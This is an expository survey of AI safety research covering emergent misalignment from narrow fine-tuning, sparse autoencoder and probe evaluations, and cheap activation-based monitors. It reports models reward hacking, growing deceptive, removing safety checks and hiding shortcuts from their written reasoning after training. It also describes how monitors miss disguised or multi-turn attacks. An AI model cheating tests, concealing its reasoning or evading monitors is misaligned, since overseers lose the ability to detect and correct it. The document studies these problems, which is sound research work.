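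Training a model to give bad medical advice can make it misbehave in general, even though the bad medical advice alone would satisfy the training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without misbehaving more broadly, but only if training adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. Without the penalty, training settles on general misbehaviour, which is the more stable and efficient solution.

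*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether broad misalignment depends on something already present in the model before fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, no broad misalignment appeared. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't establish a general way to prevent misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 32-billion-parameter model away from a similar direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%.

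In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reached a similar explanation in a much larger model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, from law to car maintenance, and saw broad misalignment each time. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, to reward a reasoning model for bad advice. This also produced broad misalignment, although a score carries far less information than a written example. Like the rank-one result, this suggests that training draws on something the model already has.

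"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" investigates what changes inside a model when fine-tuning makes it broadly misaligned. It compares the features active before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate villains.

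The feature may also be useful as a warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the usual test questions still showed no misalignment at that level. The OpenAI group could also reverse the misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn then found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. To trace the features to training data, the group searched a million documents from an open pre-training collection for matching text, and retrieved stories about villains and domination. Outsiders can't run that search on GPT-4o's training data because OpenAI hasn't released it.

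### How far to trust the rates

A misalignment rate depends partly on the grading method. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), researchers at ETH Zurich graded the same answers with different judge models and cut-offs, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on strange but harmless data. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, or something similar, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour.

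Those figures are similar to the 4.7% for insecure code in the open-weight Qwen model. A rate that low means little without a control, but Drake and Eberstadt found no misaligned answers among 400 from a control version trained on secure code. Neither strange data nor a lenient judge could plausibly explain rates of 30% or 40%.

It is less certain how quickly good examples can realign a model. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the apparently rapid realignment from a few good examples came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Epifano matched the lengths and still found that correct medical answers reduced misalignment more than general chat did. After 107 further training steps, the misalignment rate was 2.4% with the medical answers and 14.9% with the chat.

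A single misalignment rate can also miss changes in particular behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 data sets each and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on Betley's eight questions but noticeably increased discrimination.

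### Faults trained in on purpose

The main objection to model organisms is that a deliberate fault may differ from one that arises in ordinary training, and there is good evidence that it can. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 model organisms, including six of Turner's, with the models they came from. The differences in activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. A detection method could therefore do well on such models and fail on a fault that developed gradually while the model was learning many other things.

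Careless training can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published model organisms, each with a hidden decision rule, using a gentler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The originals had scored only 86% as high as the base model on chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. Where retraining restored more of a model's general ability, one common interpretability tool became better at recovering the hidden rule. They recommend that researchers check for general ability and naturalness as well as the fault itself.

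This objection applies less to emergent misalignment than to most model organisms, because researchers don't train the broad misbehaviour in directly. They train a model on bad medical advice, for example, and it generalises to talk of enslaving humanity. But the training data is still artificial, since most of the data sets consist entirely of wrong answers that another model was instructed to write. When the OpenAI group mixed in correct answers, the minimum share of bad data that produced the effect ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. When the group used mistakes that people had really made, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned once it had excluded models that had become incoherent.

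Reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat the test that scores it, is a more realistic source of bad habits. OpenAI's models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test, but they became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found broad misalignment after a model learned to cheat in the company's real training environments. They had first told the model about the available cheats, so the cheating was not entirely accidental. This is still the best evidence that the effect can arise outside artificial data sets, but the experiment required training environments that universities don't have.

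### From small models to large ones

Betley and colleagues argue in the supplement to their *Nature* article that emergent misalignment grows with model size. They cite the gap between GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, and two studies in which Qwen3-32B showed more emergent misalignment than Qwen3-8B. Turner's group also saw rates rise with size, except in Gemma models. The Zurich comparison doesn't fit this pattern. Its score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so a model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5.

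| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average score over 13 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |

Here the smaller Qwen3 scores higher than the larger one. The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, score lowest. Recent models may resist the effect, but Domingues and colleagues point out that Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture and that their adapters left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched. Ministral's high score may partly reflect damage to the model, which also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability. Each score rests on one training run per data set, because repeating all 104 runs would have cost too much.

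Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning can change the result. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with both methods, and found 3.4% misaligned answers with a rank-32 adapter but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Training on bad medical advice, however, caused broad misalignment with both methods. A university group that only has enough compute for LoRA could therefore mistake a property of LoRA for a property of fine-tuning in general.

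The explanation for the misbehaviour has been more consistent across models than the rate at which it occurs. Separate teams studying a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o both found directions in the activations that could switch the misbehaviour on and off, and correct examples reduced it in both models. But both teams were looking for the cause of an effect that Betley's group had already demonstrated in GPT-4o. Anyone who had tried the insecure-code data only on small models would probably have seen almost no misbehaviour and not pursued it.

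## Checking interpretability methods against simple baselines

OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on a model's activations. The researchers who studied the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model found a direction with a similar effect by subtracting one average from another, which takes very little compute. If simple methods like this work as well as autoencoders, a group with little compute loses little by using them. Two university groups tested whether they do in early 2025, using autoencoders that Google had already trained.

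Both methods belong to interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Safety researchers hope to use it to explain unexpected behaviour and detect deception that isn't visible in the model's answers. The main difficulty is that a single number in a model's activations often responds to several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than a layer has numbers. Each concept has its own direction, a pattern across many numbers, and the directions overlap.

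### How a sparse autoencoder works

The purpose of a sparse autoencoder is to separate the overlapping concepts. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each feature in a dictionary. Its decoder turns f back into an approximation of the activations, x̂. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define the two parts as follows:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

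x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. The function σ sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts all of these, including the thresholds, to minimise the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero features and λ is the penalty for each one.

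Suppose a layer has two numbers per token, and the model represents baseball with the direction (1, 0), French with (0, 1) and cooking with (0.6, 0.8). A token in a passage about cooking has x = (3, 4), which is five times the cooking direction. Neither number alone represents cooking, because baseball also raises the first and French also raises the second.

Suppose the encoder multiplies the matching entries of x and each direction, adds the products, and sets any total below 4.5 to zero. The totals are 3 for baseball, 4 for French and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for cooking, so f = (0, 0, 5). The decoder multiplies the cooking direction by 5 and gets (3, 4) back. The error is zero and one feature is active, so the loss is λ. An encoder that produced (3, 4, 0) would also reconstruct x exactly, but its loss would be 2λ because two features are active, so the penalty favours the explanation with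 one concept.

The method can go wrong even in this small example. A faint mention of baseball, x = (2, 0), stays below every threshold, so no feature activates and the squared error is 4. A passage that combined baseball at strength 3 with French at strength 4 would produce the same x as cooking, and the autoencoder would label it as cooking. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the features match the concepts the model uses.

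The autoencoder learns its features without concept labels. After training, another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of the feature. The website Neuronpedia publishes these descriptions for Google's autoencoders. Researchers can then detect a concept by checking whether its feature is active. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text.

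### Stanford's test of detecting and steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods at both tasks. They tested two layers in each of two open-weight Google models, Gemma 2 with two billion and nine billion parameters, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of autoencoder features, which should have favoured the autoencoders.

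For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that included it, and the Gemma model wrote ordinary answers that did not. The simpler methods were trained on 144 of these examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. Difference-in-means, the method that needs the least compute, subtracts averages as the Qwen researchers did, but between passages with and without the concept. The detection test also included harder passages, which used a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense.

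In the steering test, a model answered ordinary requests while each method pushed it towards a concept. GPT-4o-mini then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. In one example, Wu and colleagues asked the larger model to explain natural selection and used an autoencoder feature to push it towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The model described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. The answer received 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, which gave an overall score of 1.2.

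| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
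| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it. Simple methods scored well, but the autoencoder scored badly when Wu and colleagues chose its features by their published descriptions. When they used the labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, its score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The autoencoder therefore usually contained a useful feature, but choosing by description often missed it. Wu and colleagues accept that the low scores are partly due to the descriptions, which tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

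The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. The result may not hold for concepts that don't show in word choice, such as an intention to deceive.

Better feature selection did not help with steering, where even difference-in-means scored higher than the autoencoder. Prompting, in which a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to bring up the concept, scored highest. Gemma has been trained extensively to follow instructions. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came closest to fine-tuning among the methods that change activations.

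### 113 data sets at MIT

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked a narrower question with much more varied data. They collected 113 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, for tasks such as recognising spam, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and guessing whether a headline ran on the front page. They recorded the activations of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at the last token of each text, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the labels from those activations.

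The ordinary probes used the activations directly and covered five methods, from logistic regression to a small neural network. The autoencoder probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help when data were poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

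A researcher who tries many methods and reports the best test score will often find one that scores well by luck. To avoid this, the MIT group picked the best method for each data set on separate validation data and only then looked at the test score. They did this once with ordinary probes alone and once with autoencoder probes included. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and the average test score was slightly lower than with ordinary probes alone.

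On average, the autoencoders also gave no meaningful improvement in any of the tests with poor data. The group reduced the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Flipping labels made the validation data unreliable too, so in those tests the group compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The group found the same result when it repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B with autoencoders from a different collection.

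They also tested eight data sets in which the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on these, in one case because a feature represented an English expression more than the idea of a living room. The feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified the English phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999. After the group translated the texts into French, it scored only 0.64 and did not respond to the French phrase at all.

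Several apparent successes disappeared when the group improved the baselines. A feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences revealed many wrong labels in a well-known grammar data set, but logistic regression found the same kind of errors. Another feature showed that the AI-written texts in one data set were more likely to end with a full stop, and logistic regression showed this too. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes on a single data set, using features from every token in the text. When the MIT group did the same on 60 data sets, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with the last token only. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

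The one positive result that held up came from the grammar sentences with wrong labels, where the single autoencoder feature matched the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did. The feature had not learned from the faulty labels, which is an advantage when good labels are hard to get.

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, a month after the MIT study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also published negative results. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Linear probes on the ordinary activations were close to perfect, and probes on autoencoder features did worse. The team announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on autoencoders.

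This carries some weight because the team had built Gemma Scope, the collection of autoencoders that both universities used. But it isn't fully independent of the MIT study, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Nanda later explained that the decision rested on more than one experiment. Attempts at several practical tasks had failed, the autoencoders missed concepts or represented them poorly, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things.

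Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing is the wrong test. Even a perfect autoencoder, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not make probes generalise better. With good labelled examples, an ordinary probe can search the activations directly for whatever separates the two classes. A probe trained on an autoencoder's features can use only what the autoencoder kept, and autoencoders always lose some information. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few recognisable concepts.

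Marks's objection is right about what probing can prove, but the autoencoder's poor result is still a problem. If the model uses harmful intent as a concept and the autoencoder found it, a probe on the autoencoder's features should perform at least nearly as well as an ordinary probe. Nanda argued that the large gap meant either that the autoencoder had missed the concept or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

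### Discovery and better autoencoders

The strongest remaining argument for autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. The simple methods in the Stanford and MIT studies start from labelled examples or, for prompting, a description of the concept, so a researcher must already know what to look for. OpenAI's researchers, for example, didn't have to name the toxic persona concept before they found the feature, whereas the Qwen researchers first had to sort answers into aligned and misaligned ones.

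Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's value to discovering unexpected problems. He attributes a larger share to cases where researchers know what they want to remove but can't get data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. With an autoencoder, a researcher can read descriptions of the features and switch off the features that concern gender, without collecting labelled examples of gender. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. A member of the DeepMind team replied that autoencoders may still be useful for generating hypotheses, but that nobody had established whether they do this better than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

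Other researchers have tried to narrow the gap with better features or better descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most reliably and kept the best 50 pairs from each forum. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but fell short of prompting.

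The improvement is real, but it doesn't reverse the Stanford result. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that matched their tags well. Someone who wants to steer a model usually has a particular concept in mind, and the dictionary may not contain it. The LoRA score came from Wu's original concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on those concepts, so the tags were probably easier. The method also relies on human labels, which loses part of the advantage of learning without them. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

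Newer autoencoder designs have made little difference on the MIT data sets. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs and found a slight upward trend that could have been due to chance. The design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) clearly beat earlier ones on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for autoencoders, but did only marginally better on the 113 MIT data sets.

New evidence also suggests that the features may not be the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. As in the cooking example, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations fairly well from the wrong parts. On real models, autoencoders with part of the network left at its random starting values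 did only 3% to 8% worse on a probing test than fully trained ones.

At the end of 2026, there is good evidence against using autoencoders to detect concepts that researchers can already label, and somewhat weaker evidence against using them for steering. The case for using them to discover unknown concepts rests on individual successes such as the toxic persona feature. Discovery has had no broad comparison like the MIT study, partly because it is hard to score a method on finding things nobody knew were there. The MIT researchers wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that some future form of autoencoder might prove useful even if the current ones are not.

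### What Google's release cost

The two universities could test Google's autoencoders only because Google released them publicly. The release, Gemma Scope, contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity, and covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Google trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. Lieberum and colleagues report that the work used more than 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

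Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that is roughly 35 times the computation used to pre-train Pythia-1B, and would take about nine months on four H100s at the speed the Brown group projected for Pythia. Renting the GPUs would cost around $50,000, which a well-funded university group might be able to afford. Storage would be harder to arrange, since Google saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

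Training a single autoencoder takes far fewer resources. Based on Google's figures, training one with 131,072 features would take about a day on eight of its older TPUv3 chips, once the activations are on disk. Storing the activations for one layer of the nine-billion-parameter model takes about 100 tebibytes, or six of the same drives. Smaller experiments need even less. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used 50 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what most of Google's autoencoders were trained on, and repeated the training from five random starting points.

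The Stanford and MIT groups used only a few layers, so they could perhaps have trained their own autoencoders. But critics could then easily have blamed a negative result on flaws in that training. Using Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, which Wu and colleagues considered the best collection available for Gemma models, made that objection much weaker.

Google has continued to release such tools despite its change of priorities. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest is no bigger than the largest Gemma 2 model, and the first Gemma Scope already included autoencoders for three of that model's layers. Outside researchers can therefore test newer models than in 2025 but not larger ones, and Google still chooses which models the tools cover.

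### What a small group can check

Once a company has released a model and its autoencoders, testing them takes little compute. The MIT data sets averaged about 3,000 texts each, with at most 1,024 tokens per text. Running all of them through the nine-billion-parameter model once takes at most 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which an H100 at a fifth of its peak speed could do in under nine hours for less than $20. Training the probes takes more runs, but the probes are much smaller models. At Stanford, the training examples for all 2,000 concepts cost about $16. Generating and grading the steered answers cost more, and the group had enough resources to try full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts in the smaller model. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment for most forums on one H100 machine within 24 hours, and for some on a single RTX 4090 gaming card.

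Choosing fair comparisons takes most of the work. The MIT group's results changed when they gave the ordinary probes access to every token, which took thought and programming time but no large cluster. Researchers who develop a new method have less reason to spend weeks improving the baselines it is compared with, but outsiders can do this, and others can reuse what they produce. The 113 data sets, for example, have become a standard test for new autoencoders.

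These studies can't show how useful autoencoders are on frontier models. The steering gap between prompting and autoencoders may grow with model size. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the two-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the nine-billion-parameter model, while the score for autoencoders stayed at about 0.17. But two models from one family are too few to establish a trend, and a frontier model may represent abstract concepts, such as deception, more clearly than a small one. Anthropic has trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI has trained them on GPT-4o, but outsiders can't repeat the MIT test on either model because it requires the model's activations.

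## Building cheap monitors from a model's internal activations

The probes that outperformed autoencoders at MIT can also monitor a model while people are using it. A monitor reads another model's inputs, outputs or activations and flags signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The most obvious monitor is a second language model that reads every conversation, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations the model already computes.

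### How a probe becomes a monitor

Researchers start with labelled examples, some that the monitor should flag (label 1) and some that it should ignore (label 0). They run each text through the model and save the activations at one layer. A text of n tokens gives n lists of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. Because texts differ in length, the researchers combine these lists into a single one, most simply by averaging them:

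x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

Logistic regression then turns the average into a probability p that the text deserves a flag:

p = σ(w·x̄ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x̄, and b is a constant. The product w·x̄ means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of this loss over the examples, where y is the label:

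loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is close to zero when p is close to the label and very large when the probe is confident and wrong.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A text with average activations of (1.5, 0.5) gets 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. The researchers must then choose a threshold above which the monitor flags a text. A lower threshold catches more real cases but causes more false alarms, so they normally set it using separate validation data.

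In Llama 3.3 70B, each token's activations at a given layer are a list of 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe on that layer needs about 16,000 multiplications and additions per token. The model itself performs about 140 billion, over eight million times as many. The probe adds this little computation only if the model is already processing the text. Probing any other text also requires running the model on it.

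### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language-model monitors in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The lead researchers worked in the LASR Labs programme, with collaborators at universities including Cambridge and Harvard. The team called a conversation high-stakes if the text indicated that it might lead to significant harm, as when a user asks a chatbot for medical advice. A flag therefore means that the conversation deserves a closer look, not that the user or the model has done anything wrong.

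GPT-4o wrote the training set of about 8,000 messages. When the group asked it directly for high-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words. So the group first had it invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, such as a chemical plant polluting the sea and a school composting project that students had lost interest in. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people might send in each situation, in four languages and several tones. The group discarded messages that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, and used a word-counting classifier to remove those whose stakes could be guessed from words like "minor".

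The 6,461 test messages, half of them high-stakes, came from six existing collections, including medical records, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses tools. GPT-4o labelled these too, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes rather than a more general one. This is less of a worry because the group labelled a sample by hand and found that people agreed with GPT-4o about as well as with each other.

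Of the six ways of combining tokens that the group tried, it chose the attention probe, which the MIT researchers had introduced in their study of autoencoders. It learns a second list of weights, q, that determines how much each token counts:

p = σ(a₁(w·x₁) + … + aₙ(w·xₙ)), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / [exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ)]

The group measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of real cases a monitor catches against the share of harmless cases it flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one, as in the Stanford detection test. For example, if two real cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the real case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

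The attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using layer 31 of 80, had an average AUROC of 0.916 over the six test sets. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.887. Prompted language models with one billion parameters scored 0.77 or less. Llama 3.3 70B did better than the probe when prompted to judge the stakes itself, though the paper gives its score as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The probe beat a 12-billion-parameter Gemma that the group fine-tuned as a monitor on the same synthetic messages, but it did not beat a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned the same way. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse than the probe, so this test depended less on vocabulary than Stanford's did.

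McKenzie and colleagues calculate that the attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, while a monitor with eight billion parameters needs 16 billion, about a million times as many. They seem to have counted only half of the probe's operations, but a ratio of 500,000 would be just as good in practice. The comparison leaves out training, but training a probe took at most two hours on a single A100 once the activations were on disk. Computing for the whole project, including the failed experiments, cost about $7,000.

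Adding as few as 32 messages from the same source as the test to the probe's training data clearly improved its performance, and with more of them the probe outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The group didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so it is unknown which kind of monitor would gain more.

The probe did worst on the mental-health posts, where it scored below almost every language-model monitor, and the group could not explain why. Single words could also mislead it. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered if that was wrong, but rated the message as low-stakes when the word "emergency" was removed.

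### Why rare cases need a second monitor

Half of the test messages were high-stakes, but in most real services the share would be far lower. Suppose 1,000 messages in a million are high-stakes, and a probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 high-stakes messages and 9,990 others, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. On a balanced test set, about 99% of its flags would be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this drop because it doesn't depend on how common high-stakes messages are.

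A service that blocked every flagged message would block eleven harmless messages for each real case it caught. It can instead pass the flagged messages to a slower and more accurate monitor, which then processes only 10,890 messages, or 1.1% of the traffic. If the second monitor catches 90% of the real cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages, it will flag 810 real cases and about 100 harmless ones, so 89% of its flags will be correct. This calculation assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, which is optimistic because both may well misclassify the same messages.

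The 90% is optimistic too. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe in the McKenzie study caught only 43% of high-stakes messages, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. In the example, a probe that caught 43% would miss 570 of the 1,000 real cases, which would never reach the second monitor. McKenzie and colleagues suggest accepting false-alarm rates of 20% to 40% in the first stage, where a false alarm only uses some extra computing. But at 20%, the second monitor would process about 200,000 messages, so the probe would reduce its work by a factor of five instead of ninety.

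In their own two-stage system, the second monitor read the messages whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores. When the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was the second monitor and read 40% of the messages, the system had the same AUROC as that monitor alone reading all of them. The median rule makes sense when half the messages are high-stakes, but the group does not recommend it for real services, where the message with the median score is almost certainly harmless.

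### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, informed by the findings of Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The team built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to detect because many legitimate questions about computer security look like them. The team also cites two Anthropic studies that found that probes are promising for detecting misuse and that they need little compute.

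The simpler probes failed on much longer inputs. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by whole code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
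| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Probe selected by Google | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid disrupting ordinary users.

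The linear probe fails because it averages across all tokens. A request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up one nine-thousandth of the average, so the harmless code around it outweighs it. An attention probe gives the request more weight, but so many other tokens can still outweigh it. Google's selected probe moves a ten-token window along the text, calculates a weighted average within each window and keeps the highest result, so the length of the surrounding text no longer dilutes the request.

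Relying on the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because more tokens can trigger one. A variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory.

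Google's design combines the attention probe from MIT with the moving window that McKenzie and colleagues had introduced seven months earlier. In the McKenzie team's tests, the window had done worse than a plain average, but none of their texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens. University researchers and their collaborators supplied both main parts of the design, but the failure that made the window necessary appeared only when Google tested prompts as long as those Gemini's users can send.

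Google also tested a two-stage system. The probe passes prompts that score below a low threshold, flags those that score above a high one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the system made fewer errors than either monitor alone. Even when the system cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone, it still did better than Flash. The margins of error are wide, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

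Other changes in the input remain a problem. In conversations that became malicious only after several turns, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks and Flash 14%. Among attacks that another model had reworded to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The team concludes that probes need varied training data as well as a good design. A company that sees its own traffic can collect such data more easily than a university can.

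### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A monitor can also read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps in its reasoning. A plan to cheat on a test, for example, may appear there before the model acts on it. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and written reasoning. This works only as long as the model includes what it is doing in its written reasoning.

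Google found that training can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

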